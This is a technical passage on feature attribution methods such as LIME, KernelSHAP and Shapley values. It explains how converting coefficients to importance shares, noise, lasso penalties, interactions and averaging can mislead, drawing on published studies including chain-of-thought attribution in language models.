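Studies that compare attribution methods usually rescale the scores because each method has its own scale. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods, including KernelSHAP, on models trained on databases with up to 140 columns. Its response variable is the average distance between the original predictions and the predictions with some columns replaced. As with gSMILE's distances, important columns therefore tend to get negative coefficients, and taking absolute values ranks them highest.

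They then apply min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest absolute score and divides by the range, so the top column gets 1 and the bottom column gets 0. In a large database where many columns hardly matter, this is nearly the same as dividing by the largest score. With only a few columns, the scaling can mislead badly. In the search engine example, both names would get 1 and the city would get 0, although the city's coefficient is 0.4.

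On this scale, most methods gave very low scores to the vast majority of columns. The exception was mask learning, which looks for a small set of columns enough to preserve the predictions. In tasks that predict a quantity, it gave a considerably larger proportion of columns scores between 0.9 and 1.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use shares to study the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. They split the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences or paragraphs, and fit a separate linear surrogate for each output unit. Each surrogate predicts the average log-probability of the tokens in its output unit, with all the earlier units as features. By default, they remove one unit at a time and use no penalty, so the coefficients are the leave-one-out effects.

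For each output unit, Wei and colleagues compute an input fraction, the prompt's share of the total absolute coefficients of all earlier units. This fraction tends to fall as the reasoning gets longer because more units count toward the total. If the prompt has five units and all earlier units have equal absolute coefficients, the input fraction is 50% after five units of reasoning and 5% after 95. Wei and colleagues therefore also compute an input ratio, the average absolute coefficient of the prompt units divided by the average over all earlier units. This ratio equals 1 in both cases.

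Across four models, the input ratio generally started high, fell gradually, and then rose to a peak between the middle of the output and about 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues interpret this rise as the model going back to the question to check an answer it has reached, but they have not yet confirmed this interpretation.

They also report the average absolute score without any division. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this was 0.226 for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.047 for one with 8 billion. On average, removing a unit changed the log-probability of later units almost five times as much in the larger model, a difference that converting the scores to shares would have removed. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the larger model writes shorter reasoning with fewer units.

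### Entropy as a measure of concentration

Importance shares are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities, so one can compute their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i\ln s_i .$$

The entropy is 0 when one feature has the whole share and ln d when all d features have equal shares. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* uses it to measure the complexity of an explanation, treating an explanation as simplest when it points to a single feature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the measure to token scores. Wei and colleagues divide the entropy by ln d so it always lies between 0 and 1. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, also normalises the entropy so that samples with different numbers of features are comparable.

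In the search engine example, the normalised entropy is 0.995 because the three shares are almost equal. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that entropy is convenient to compute but may not reflect how people think of complexity. Three equal shares, for instance, have the maximum entropy but are easy to understand.

### High relative importance in an uninformative area

A feature's large share of the absolute scores doesn't prove that the model learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it carried information about the answer. In the second it was on half of each, and in the third on none. For test images with the watermark, the average absolute score in the watermarked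 area was about twice the average over the whole image, whichever set the model had trained on.

The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio, depending on the attribution method. Whether the model had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. The five methods in the study use the model's internals instead of masks, so the result may not apply to weighted least squares. Absolute values may also hide part of the difference. If a model has learned that the watermark indicates a dog, the signed scores at the watermark should mostly have the same sign, which a measure based on absolute values can't detect.

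### Other ways to scale the coefficients

With coefficients of 0.6, −0.6 and 0.1, the common ways of scaling give the following results:

| Scaling | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value divided by the sum of absolute values | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Signed value divided by the sum of absolute values | 46% | −46% | 8% |
| Signed value divided by the sum of signed values | 600% | −600% | 100% |
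| Absolute value divided by the largest one | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Min-max scaling of absolute values | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Square divided by the sum of squares | 49% | 49% | 1% |

Dividing each signed coefficient by the sum of the absolute coefficients keeps all the information in the unsigned shares and adds the sign. The unsigned shares seem preferable only for a pie chart, which can't show negative values.

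Dividing by the signed sum works for Shapley values that all have the same sign, because each result is then a fraction of the total change in the response. When positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the percentages become too extreme to interpret as shares, as in the table.

When coefficients are divided by the largest one, adding unimportant features to the fit doesn't lower the other features' scores. However, every score depends on how precisely the largest coefficient is estimated.

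Squared coefficients have an exact interpretation when the fit uses all masks with equal weights. The mask digits are then uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1/4, so the variance of the surrogate's predictions is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{predictions})=\tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i^2 .$$

Feature i's share of the linear part's variance is therefore its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients. For the search engine, this gives 38% for each name and 24% for the city. Multiplying by the R-squared of 0.73 gives the shares of the whole response's variance, about 27% for each name and 18% for the city. The surrogate misses the remaining 27%, so the misfit is on the same scale as the scores.

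A drawback of squaring is that it makes small features look even smaller. A feature with a tenth of the largest coefficient gets a hundredth of the largest share. The variance interpretation also fails for KernelSHAP, because its mask digits are correlated. *BayLIME* (2020), the paper on the Bayesian variant of LIME from the last section, divides the coefficients by the square root of their sum of squares to compare repeated runs. Squaring these scaled coefficients gives the squared shares.

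Another option is to divide each absolute coefficient by its standard error, which *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) calls a natural choice for linear models. For fair-coin masks with equal weights, all the slopes have about the same standard error, so this hardly changes the shares.

### Merging features with opposite effects

In the example with coefficients of 0.6, −0.6 and 0.1, suppose that features 1 and 2 are two halves of a sentence, and the analyst treats the sentence as one feature. Without interactions, the merged feature's coefficient is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Feature 3 then has the only nonzero coefficient, so its share rises from 8% to 100%, even though the model, the input and feature 3's effect of 0.1 are unchanged.

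Without interactions, merging features lowers the denominator or leaves it unchanged, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The shares of all the other features therefore rise or stay the same. Splitting a feature has the opposite effect. If a paragraph has a coefficient of 0.4 and its two sentences have coefficients of 0.9 and −0.5, splitting it raises its contribution to the denominator from 0.4 to 1.4, and every other feature's share falls.

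An analyst can score a group without refitting the surrogate by adding its coefficients in one of two ways. Adding the signed coefficients and then taking the absolute value gives 0 for the sentence above, which is the effect of removing the whole sentence. Adding the absolute values gives 1.2 and a share of 92%, which measures the total size of the parts' individual effects, even if they cancel. Wei and colleagues add absolute values when they compute the input fraction, so a prompt with two opposing sentences can get a large input fraction even if removing both would change nothing. *DocXEval* describes its scores as "normalized absolute group-aggregated attribution scores", which suggests that it adds the scores within each group before taking the absolute value.

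### How noise inflates the shares of unimportant features

The estimate of a coefficient whose true value is zero is equally likely to come out positive or negative, and these errors cancel on average. Their absolute values don't. If the errors are approximately normal with standard error s, the expected absolute value is

$$E|\hat\beta_i|=s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80\,s .$$

The bias shrinks quickly as the true coefficient grows. The expected absolute value is 1.17s when the true coefficient is s, and 2.02s when it is 2s. With many features, however, the small biases in the denominator add up.

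Take 20 features, of which one has a coefficient of 1 and the others have none, and let the spread σ of the responses around the surrogate be 1. With 100 fair-coin masks, the standard error 2σ/√n is 0.2, so each irrelevant feature has an expected absolute coefficient of 0.16. Nineteen of them add up to about 3.0. The real feature should have a share of 100%, but it gets about 1/(1 + 3.0), or 25%. The squared coefficients are less sensitive to noise:

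| Masks | Standard error | Real feature's share | Real feature's squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 25% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 51% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 77% | 99% |

Reaching a share of 95% would take about 330,000 masks. The ranking is reliable with far fewer, because with 100 masks the real coefficient is already five standard errors from zero.

The same problem affects entropy. The true entropy in this example is 0, but the estimated normalised entropy is around 0.85 with 100 masks and still about 0.4 with 10,000. Two models can therefore differ in entropy just because the analyst used more masks for one, or because one has more interactions and so a larger σ.

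Averaging over repeated runs helps only if the analyst averages the signed coefficients and then takes absolute values. Ten runs with 100 masks each then give the real feature a share of 51%, the same as a single run with 1,000 masks. Averaging the absolute values from the ten runs leaves the share at about 25%.

Bootstrap intervals for the shares don't fix the bias either. Each resample adds new noise to estimates that are already noisy, so the resampled shares of the real feature centre on about 19%. The interval can look precise and still be far from the true value of 100%. Intervals for the signed coefficients don't have this problem.

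### When no feature matters

Suppose a language model's yes-or-no answer varies by chance and doesn't depend on any of the 20 sentences in the prompt. The true coefficients are all zero, but chance makes the estimates nonzero, and the shares still add up to 100%. The top sentence typically gets around 14%, nearly three times the 5% it would get from an equal split, and someone who sees this in a bar chart may well mistake it for a real effect.

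Increasing the number of masks from 100 to 10,000 makes all the coefficients about a tenth as large, but their sum shrinks by the same factor, so the shares stay just as uneven. The analyst can detect the problem only from numbers that the division discards, such as the raw coefficients and their standard errors. With a deterministic model that ignores all the features, however, the problem is obvious, because every coefficient is exactly zero and the shares are undefined.

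### Averaging over several inputs

Researchers combine the scores for many inputs to describe a model as a whole. The result depends on whether they average the scores before or after converting them to shares. Suppose a model has two features, with coefficients of 10 and 0 on one input and 0 and 1 on another. Averaging the absolute coefficients first gives 5 and 0.5, or shares of 91% and 9%. Computing the shares for each input first gives 100% and 0%, then 0% and 100%, which average to 50% each.

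Averaging the absolute coefficients before converting them to shares shows which feature moves the output most over the whole dataset, but a few inputs with large effects can decide the result. Averaging the shares gives every input equal weight, including inputs where no feature matters and the shares are mostly noise. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) averages absolute SHAP values over the evaluation data, then scales the results to add up to 1. Wei and colleagues divide first, computing an input fraction for each output unit and then averaging over many examples.

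*NormLime* (2019) combines elements of both approaches by averaging a feature's absolute LIME coefficients over inputs, with more weight on inputs where the feature has a high relative importance. A coefficient of 1 counts for more on an input where the other features have small coefficients. For the two inputs above, the features' scores still have a ratio of 10 to 1, because each feature has all the importance on one input.

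Averaging the signed coefficients is usually a poor choice across different inputs, although it was the right one for repeated runs on the same input. A word such as "sick" may lower the score of one review and raise that of another, and these effects would cancel in the average, making the word look unimportant.

All of this requires features that correspond across inputs. A table column such as age exists in every row, but the third sentence of one prompt is unrelated to the third sentence of another. Even for tables, *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) finds that LIME's explanations are hard to combine into a description of a group of data points, because they are specific to one input and vary with the random sample.

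### What ridge and lasso do to the shares

Whether a penalty changes the shares depends on its type. In a balanced design, such as the eight masks of the search engine example, ridge shrinks every slope by the same factor, as the last section showed, so the shares stay the same. If the digits are correlated, ridge no longer shrinks all the slopes equally, and the shares can change.

In a balanced design, lasso subtracts a fixed amount t from every absolute coefficient and sets those smaller than t to zero. A small coefficient loses a larger fraction of its value than a large one, so the large coefficients gain share. For the search engine:

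| Amount subtracted (t) | Coefficients | Importance shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 36%, 36%, 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 38%, 38%, 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% |

The true coefficients are the same in all of these rows, so the penalty can cause part of the concentration in shares computed from lasso coefficients. This applies to ContextCite, for example, if someone converts its coefficients into shares.

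The same behaviour helps when there is a lot of noise. In the example with 19 irrelevant features and 100 masks, a t of 0.4 (two standard errors) sets nearly all the irrelevant coefficients to zero. The real coefficient shrinks from 1 to about 0.6, but its share rises from 25% to about 90%, much closer to the true 100%. Lasso thus improves the shares when most features have no effect and distorts them when many features have moderate effects. Comparing fits with a few different penalties shows how much the shares depend on the assumption that most features have no effect.

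### When shares are useful and what to report with them

The main argument for shares is that people understand percentages. "This sentence accounts for 46% of the total" is easier to grasp than a coefficient of 0.6 on a log-odds scale. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) gives a student's average grade as an example where shares work perfectly. Each course has a weight, and dividing that weight by the sum of the weights gives the course's share of the final grade. The weights are positive and known exactly, and the formula is linear. Importance shares are most trustworthy when the fit comes close to those conditions.

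Shares also make it convenient to compare models or methods with different units, though many comparisons don't need them. Dineen and colleagues compared shares of absolute SHAP values with shares based on how much a model's performance changes when they rescale a feature in the test data. They used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of scores have the same proportions, and the overlap between the top-ranked features. Dividing all the scores in a list by their sum changes neither measure, so converting the scores to shares made no difference to the comparison.

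The reported average similarities are 0.79 to 0.84, apparently for the cosine. These values are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine even when they are unrelated. For example, the absolute values of two long lists of independent normal noise have a cosine of about 2/π, or 0.64.

Rankings avoid the problem of scale but exaggerate tiny differences. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues therefore treat columns as tied when their scores differ by no more than 1% of the range of scores. In some tasks, KernelSHAP and a second estimator of the same Shapley values still ranked the columns differently after both seemed to have converged. They attribute this to the difference in estimation methods, but two methods that converge to the same values should agree. As written, their regression weights the randomly drawn masks by the kernel a second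 time and omits the constraint on the sum of the coefficients, so its coefficients need not converge to Shapley values.

A few additional numbers restore most of what the shares leave out. For the search engine with 100 masks, the full report could be:

| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval | Importance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | +0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 36% |
| Surname | +0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 36% |
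| City | +0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 29% |

Below the table, the analyst would give the raw sum of the absolute coefficients (1.40) and the R-squared (0.73), and name the response and the kernel. The signs show the direction of each feature's effect, and the intervals show whether its coefficient is distinguishable from zero. The raw sum shows whether the total effect being divided into shares was large.

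The raw sum is most informative when compared with the sum that noise alone would produce, which is about 0.8 times the number of features times the standard error. For the search engine, noise alone would produce 0.8 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.12, far below the raw sum of 1.40. In the example with 19 irrelevant features, noise alone would produce 3.2 and the raw sum would be about 4.0, so the analyst should use more masks before reporting the shares.

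## What happens to the scores when features interact

A linear surrogate has no term for an interaction, but the fit doesn't throw interactions away. It adds a fraction of each one to the coefficient of every feature involved, and the fraction depends on the weights and on how many features interact. Someone who sees only the finished scores can't undo this. Take a coefficient of 0.5 from an equal-weight fit:

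- If it is simply the feature's own effect, removing the feature from the full input lowers the response by 0.5.
- If it is half of an interaction of 1 with another feature, removing the feature lowers the response by 1.
- If it is an own effect of 1 minus half of an opposing interaction of the same size, removing the feature changes nothing.

### When the response requires every feature

Suppose the response is 1 if the mask keeps every feature in a set of m and 0 otherwise, as might happen when a language model needs five facts from its prompt to solve a problem. The response is a single interaction term of size 1, so by the earlier formulas each of these features has a coefficient of 1/2^(m−1) with equal weights, a Shapley value of 1/m, and a leave-one-out effect of 1.

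Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed the equal-weight result with their shape detector, which requires every patch that contains part of the shape. They applied it to a handwritten digit from the MNIST image collection and ran LIME with its default ridge penalty and black as the replacement. Each additional patch that the shape crossed roughly halved the coefficients, as the formula predicts.

The halving is exact only for a very wide kernel. The experiment also can't show how often trained networks require several patches to be present together, because the researchers wrote the function themselves.

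When the response requires more features, the equal-weight coefficients become too small to detect. If it requires ten, each coefficient is about 0.002, and a fair-coin mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping all ten. A sample of 100 masks therefore has about a 91% chance of including no mask that keeps them all. In that case, every recorded response and every coefficient is 0, although the response to the full input is 1.

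### When any one of the features is enough

Now suppose the response is 1 if the mask keeps at least one of the m features. The same fact might appear in five places in a prompt. A feature matters only when none of the others is present, which is true of one subset in 2^(m−1). In a random order, only the first feature to arrive changes the response, and each is equally likely to be first. The equal-weight coefficients and the Shapley values are therefore the same as before:

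| Number of features (m) | Equal weights, both cases | Shapley value, both cases | Leave-one-out, all required | Leave-one-out, any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who wants to change the output has to delete only one sentence if the model needs all five, but must delete all five if any one of them is enough. Neither the equal-weight coefficients nor the Shapley values show which case applies.

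The scores match because of the way the fit compares masks. With equal weights, a coefficient is the mean response with the feature minus the mean response without it. Every mask that keeps feature i has a complement that removes it, so one can pair them up:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{z:\,z_i=1}\big[f(z)-f(\bar z)\big],$$

where z̄ is the complement of z. Only the differences between complements matter. For the full mask, the difference is 1 in both cases. For every other mask that keeps the feature, it is 0 − 0 if the response requires all the features and 1 − 1 if any one is enough. The Shapley value has the same property, because it gives a subset of the other features the same weight as the remaining ones.

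With five features, the intercept of the equal-weight fit is −0.13 if all are required and 0.81 if one is enough. However, importance shares leave the intercept out, and KernelSHAP's intercept is 0 in both cases. Weights that favour nearly full masks make the coefficients differ between the cases. If the analyst keeps each feature with probability 0.8, each of the five coefficients is 0.41 when all features are required and 0.0016 when one is enough.

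### Five strong features and a weak one

The shrinkage can put a weak feature at the top of the ranking. For example, if the response is z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅ + 0.1z₆, features 1 to 5 together add 1 only when all five are present, while feature 6 adds 0.1 whenever it is present.

| Weighting | Coefficient of each of features 1–5 | Coefficient of feature 6 | Share of each of features 1–5 | Share of feature 6 |
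|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 15% | 24% |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 9% |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 2% |

Feature 6 ranks first with equal weights and last with the other two weightings. Removing feature 6 from the full input lowers the response from 1.1 to 1.0, while removing any other feature lowers the response to 0.1.

The equal-weight ranking is correct if each of the other features has an even chance of going missing. Keeping feature 6 would then always add 0.1, while keeping feature 1 would add 1 with a probability of 1/16, or about 0.06 on average, so feature 6 is the most useful one to keep. But someone asking why a model gave a particular answer has the complete prompt, and is unlikely to be asking about a prompt with half its sentences missing.

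Replacing the product with "any one of features 1 to 5 is enough" leaves the equal-weight and Shapley rows unchanged. In the leave-one-out row, features 1 to 5 drop to 0 and feature 6 gets 100%, so the leave-one-out effect is no safer to use as the only score.

### When two features cancel each other

A feature's effect can also change sign. Suppose the response adds 1 if exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present, and feature 3 adds 0.05:

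$$f(z)=z_1+z_2-2z_1z_2+0.05z_3 .$$

Feature 1 raises the response by 1 when feature 2 is absent and lowers it by 1 when feature 2 is present. Its average effect is 0 with equal weights, and its Shapley value is also 0. The same is true of feature 2, so feature 3 gets an importance share of 100%. But removing either feature 1 or feature 2 from the full input raises the response from 0.05 to 1.05, a change 20 times as large as the effect of feature 3. The leave-one-out effects are −1, −1 and 0.05, which gives shares of 49%, 49% and 2%.

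In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) found the same problem in Integrated Gradients, a method that averages a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. They used a neural network that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on. The method gave identical scores to an input with both features off and an input with both on. The output is 0 for both inputs, so any method must give zeros here if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline and it treats the two features alike.

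Negation can create such patterns in language. "Bad" is a negative word, but in "this movie was not bad" it helps make the sentence positive because it follows "not". Janizek and colleagues also examined this sentence, and found a positive interaction between the two words in a language model that classified it correctly.

Better sampling makes the misleading result for the exactly-one response look more trustworthy. With 100 independent fair-coin masks, the coefficients of features 1 and 2 have a standard error of 0.1, so they would rarely be near zero, and an analyst might notice that they vary between runs. Adding the complement of each mask removes this error, because the responses to a mask and its complement differ only by the effect of feature 3. Every run with enough different masks therefore returns exactly 0, 0 and 0.05. A bootstrap over pairs would give intervals of zero width,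 which correctly reflect the absence of sampling error but don't show that each zero is an average of effects of +1 and −1.

### The boy on the Titanic

Gosiewska and Biecek (*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, 2020) argue against giving each feature a single score, using a random forest trained to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The model gave a two-year-old boy travelling in second class a survival probability of 0.964. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down, a method that fixes the features at the passenger's values one at a time and records how the average prediction changes.

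| Method | Sex | Ticket class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Break Down, in the order sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Break Down, in the order sex, age, class | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

LIME and SHAP give different signs for all three effects. The boy's sex gets 68% of the total importance under LIME and 12% under SHAP. Interactions may not explain all of these differences, because the two methods also create their altered inputs in different ways.

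The two Break Down rows are better evidence, since only the order differs. Second class lowers the prediction by 7 points if the boy's age is still unknown, and raises it by 48 points if it is known. Gosiewska and Biecek explain that most second-class passengers were adults, and that a child did much better in second class than in third. Before rounding, the interaction is 54.6 points, which is how much knowing either feature changes the effect of the other.

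SHAP's 0.24 for ticket class is still a correct average, since Gosiewska and Biecek prove that a Shapley value is the average of the Break Down contributions over all orders. But the 0.24 shouldn't be read as "travelling in second class raised this boy's chances by 24 points", because it doesn't compare him with an otherwise identical boy in another class. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest showing the spread of the contributions over random orders, which they call uncertainty. Unlike a standard error, this spread doesn't shrink with more samples, because it comes from the model's interactions.

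Gosiewska and Biecek's estimate of how common such cases are is less convincing. They report finding interactions in about 71% of 5,600 explanations, covering 28 datasets and four models per dataset, but the counts they list for each dataset add up to only about 36%. One of the four models was additive, so it had no interactions, yet they still found some in 15% of its explanations. They attribute this to correlations in the data. Interactions between features are clearly not rare, but the benchmark doesn't show how often they change a ranking.

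*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares models that predict the same labels. The correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5 in 35% of comparisons. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions that tree-based models can represent and linear models can't. Two models can agree on every label and still respond differently to altered inputs, so each ranking may be correct for its own model.

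### A zero score for a feature with an effect

The exactly-one response looks contrived, but the same cancellation happens in smooth models. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. Removing a feature means averaging over its values in the data, without matching them to the other feature. The SHAP value of feature 1 is then

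$$\phi_1=x_1+x_1x_2-0.3 .$$

For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, feature 1's score is exactly 0. Hiabu and colleagues split this score into 0.4 from feature 1 by itself and −0.4 from half of its interaction with feature 2. They call the score of 0 misleading because feature 1 clearly affects the output.

Feature 1's SHAP value of zero is again the average of its effects in the two orders. It raises the average output by 0.4 (from 0.6 to 1) when it comes first and lowers the output by 0.4 (from −0.7 to −1.1) when it comes second. Feature 2 gets a SHAP value of −1.7, the whole difference between this prediction and the average one, so its importance share is 100%.

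The correlation in the example only affects where the cancellation happens, although Hiabu and colleagues present the example as a combined effect of correlation and interaction. Without any correlation, the score would be x₁(1 + x₂), which is 0 for every input with x₂ = −1. Even with continuous features, where exact zeros are rare, small scores are not unusual. With x₁ = 1 and the original correlation, the SHAP value of feature 1 has an absolute value below 0.1 whenever x₂ is between −0.8 and −0.6.

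Averaging absolute SHAP values over many inputs makes feature 1 unlikely to get a score of zero. But Hiabu and colleagues point out that the average can still understate the feature's role, because the cancellation happens within each input, before the analyst takes the absolute value.

### The "refutation" of Shapley values

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge the scores against a definition of feature relevance from logic. They study functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

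In one example, the function returns 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of features 1 to 3 is 0. When every feature is 1, the output is 0. Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set does, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is the largest in absolute value, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Feature 4 therefore gets 32% of the total importance, and each relevant feature gets 23%. With equal weights, feature 4 would get 50%.

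A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0. Another of their functions uses feature 3 as a switch, returning feature 1 if the switch is 0 and feature 2 if it is 1. When all three features are 1, feature 3 has a Shapley value of 0, but it is relevant because fixing features 2 and 3 guarantees the output and fixing either alone does not.

Both scores make sense as averages. Huang and Marques-Silva remove a feature by averaging over its two possible values. In the first example, learning that feature 4 is 1 when nothing else is known raises the average output from 0.19 to 0.38, so its positive score is correct. In the switch example, learning feature 3 lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.5 if only feature 1 is known and raises it from 0.75 to 1 if only feature 2 is known. It has no effect if neither or both are known, so the contributions cancel.

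They also object that the case for Shapley values is purely axiomatic, with no proof that the values capture anything an explanation needs. As Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, note, the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies four axioms. For masks, these are:

1. Efficiency: the values add up to the full response minus the empty response.
2. Additivity: if a response is the sum of two others, so are its values.
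3. Symmetry: features with the same effect on every subset get the same value.
4. Null player: a feature that never changes the response gets zero.

Together, the four axioms determine how to divide an interaction. Additivity lets us treat each term of the polynomial separately. For the term a(T), the null player axiom gives zero to every feature outside T. Symmetry gives the features inside T equal values, and efficiency makes those values add up to a(T), so each gets a(T)/|T|. Equal-weight coefficients satisfy every axiom except efficiency.

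Huang and Marques-Silva's examples don't violate any of these axioms. The null player axiom requires a zero score only for a feature that has no effect on any subset, and their irrelevant feature 4 changes the average output for seven of the eight subsets of the other features. But the axioms don't concern which features guarantee a prediction, so they don't justify using Shapley values for that purpose. The leave-one-out effect is somewhat better for this because it is zero for every irrelevant feature, although it can also be zero for a relevant one, such as when any one of several features is enough to guarantee the prediction.

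How often this matters is unclear. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that problem cases exist for arbitrarily many features, but with five features they can guarantee only 14 functions, out of about 4.3 billion possible, that give a relevant feature a value of zero. They describe their bounds as loose, so the true number may be much larger, and they leave the distribution of such functions to later work. They also say that the NeurIPS conference did not accept the paper.

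### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution score can show how a model's output changes when a feature changes slightly. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chances of approval.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Fits with equal weights aren't complete. In the example with five strong features and a weak one, the coefficients add up to 0.41,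 while the response changes by 1.1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to ContextCite. It doesn't apply to LIME either.

The theorem considers an input x, one feature j, and a range of δ on either side of the feature's value. It makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take every value in some wider interval around this range, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling inside the interval but outside the range.
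2. For each behaviour the user wants to tell apart, the class of possible models contains every function that shows that behaviour within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues note that moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

Now take any two behaviours within the range, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. A user sees only the scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Specificity is the user's lowest probability of deciding "rising" over all models that rise, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of deciding "falling" over all models that fall. The conclusion is that

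$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Models with a single feature are enough to show why. For these models, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. A function that rises near x can be changed far away from x until its average gives a score of, say, 1. A function that falls near x can be changed in the same way, so both models have the same score. If the user decides "falling" with probability h when the score is 1, the sensitivity is at most h and the specificity is at most 1 − h.

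This argument involves only one feature, so no features interact. There are two masks, and the linear surrogate fits both exactly. The score is correct, since it equals the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline, but it doesn't measure the effect of a small change. Adding interaction terms to the surrogate can't fix this, because the replacement is still far from the original value.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features, contrasts its own impossibility result for very simple functions with that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as a result about highly nonlinear models. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof requires a rich class of models, but the individual models in it are simple, with only a few linear pieces. The point about simple functions still holds, because the exactly-one response has just two interacting features.

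The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, so scores may still work well on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x with random a, they prove that, under a condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets. This version of LIME fitted a line to slightly altered feature values, so its better results don't carry over to fits based on masks.

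### Reading a zero as "no effect"

Researchers have misread attribution scores in the way that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example from *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, where Ruishan Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

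Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to this case, but the theorem as stated requires features with a continuous range, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The exactly-one response is a more direct counterexample, because both of its interacting features have a Shapley value of zero even though removing either one changes the response by 1. The conclusions about the criteria may still be right, but a Shapley value near zero can't establish them.

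For questions like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly. That can take many evaluations when the changes are small and the features are continuous. In their example with ten features, detecting whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90%, even with a limit on how steep the model can be. Testing removal takes far fewer, since 26 runs give all the leave-one-out effects for a prompt with 25 sentences.

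### How far the defence of averages goes

The defence that the coefficients are correct averages is sound, but it helps only readers who want that average. For someone who wants to know what removing a feature would do, the error is the difference between the leave-one-out effect and the coefficient. With equal weights, this is

$$\sum_{T\ni i}a(T)\Big(1-\frac{1}{2^{|T|-1}}\Big).$$

The difference between a feature's coefficient and its leave-one-out effect depends only on the feature's interactions, because its own term cancels. If those interactions are few and small, the coefficient is close to the effect of removing the feature. Without such a limit, it can be arbitrarily far off. For example, adding c(z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂) to any response, for any number c, lowers the leave-one-out effects of features 1 and 2 by c but leaves all the equal-weight coefficients and Shapley values unchanged.

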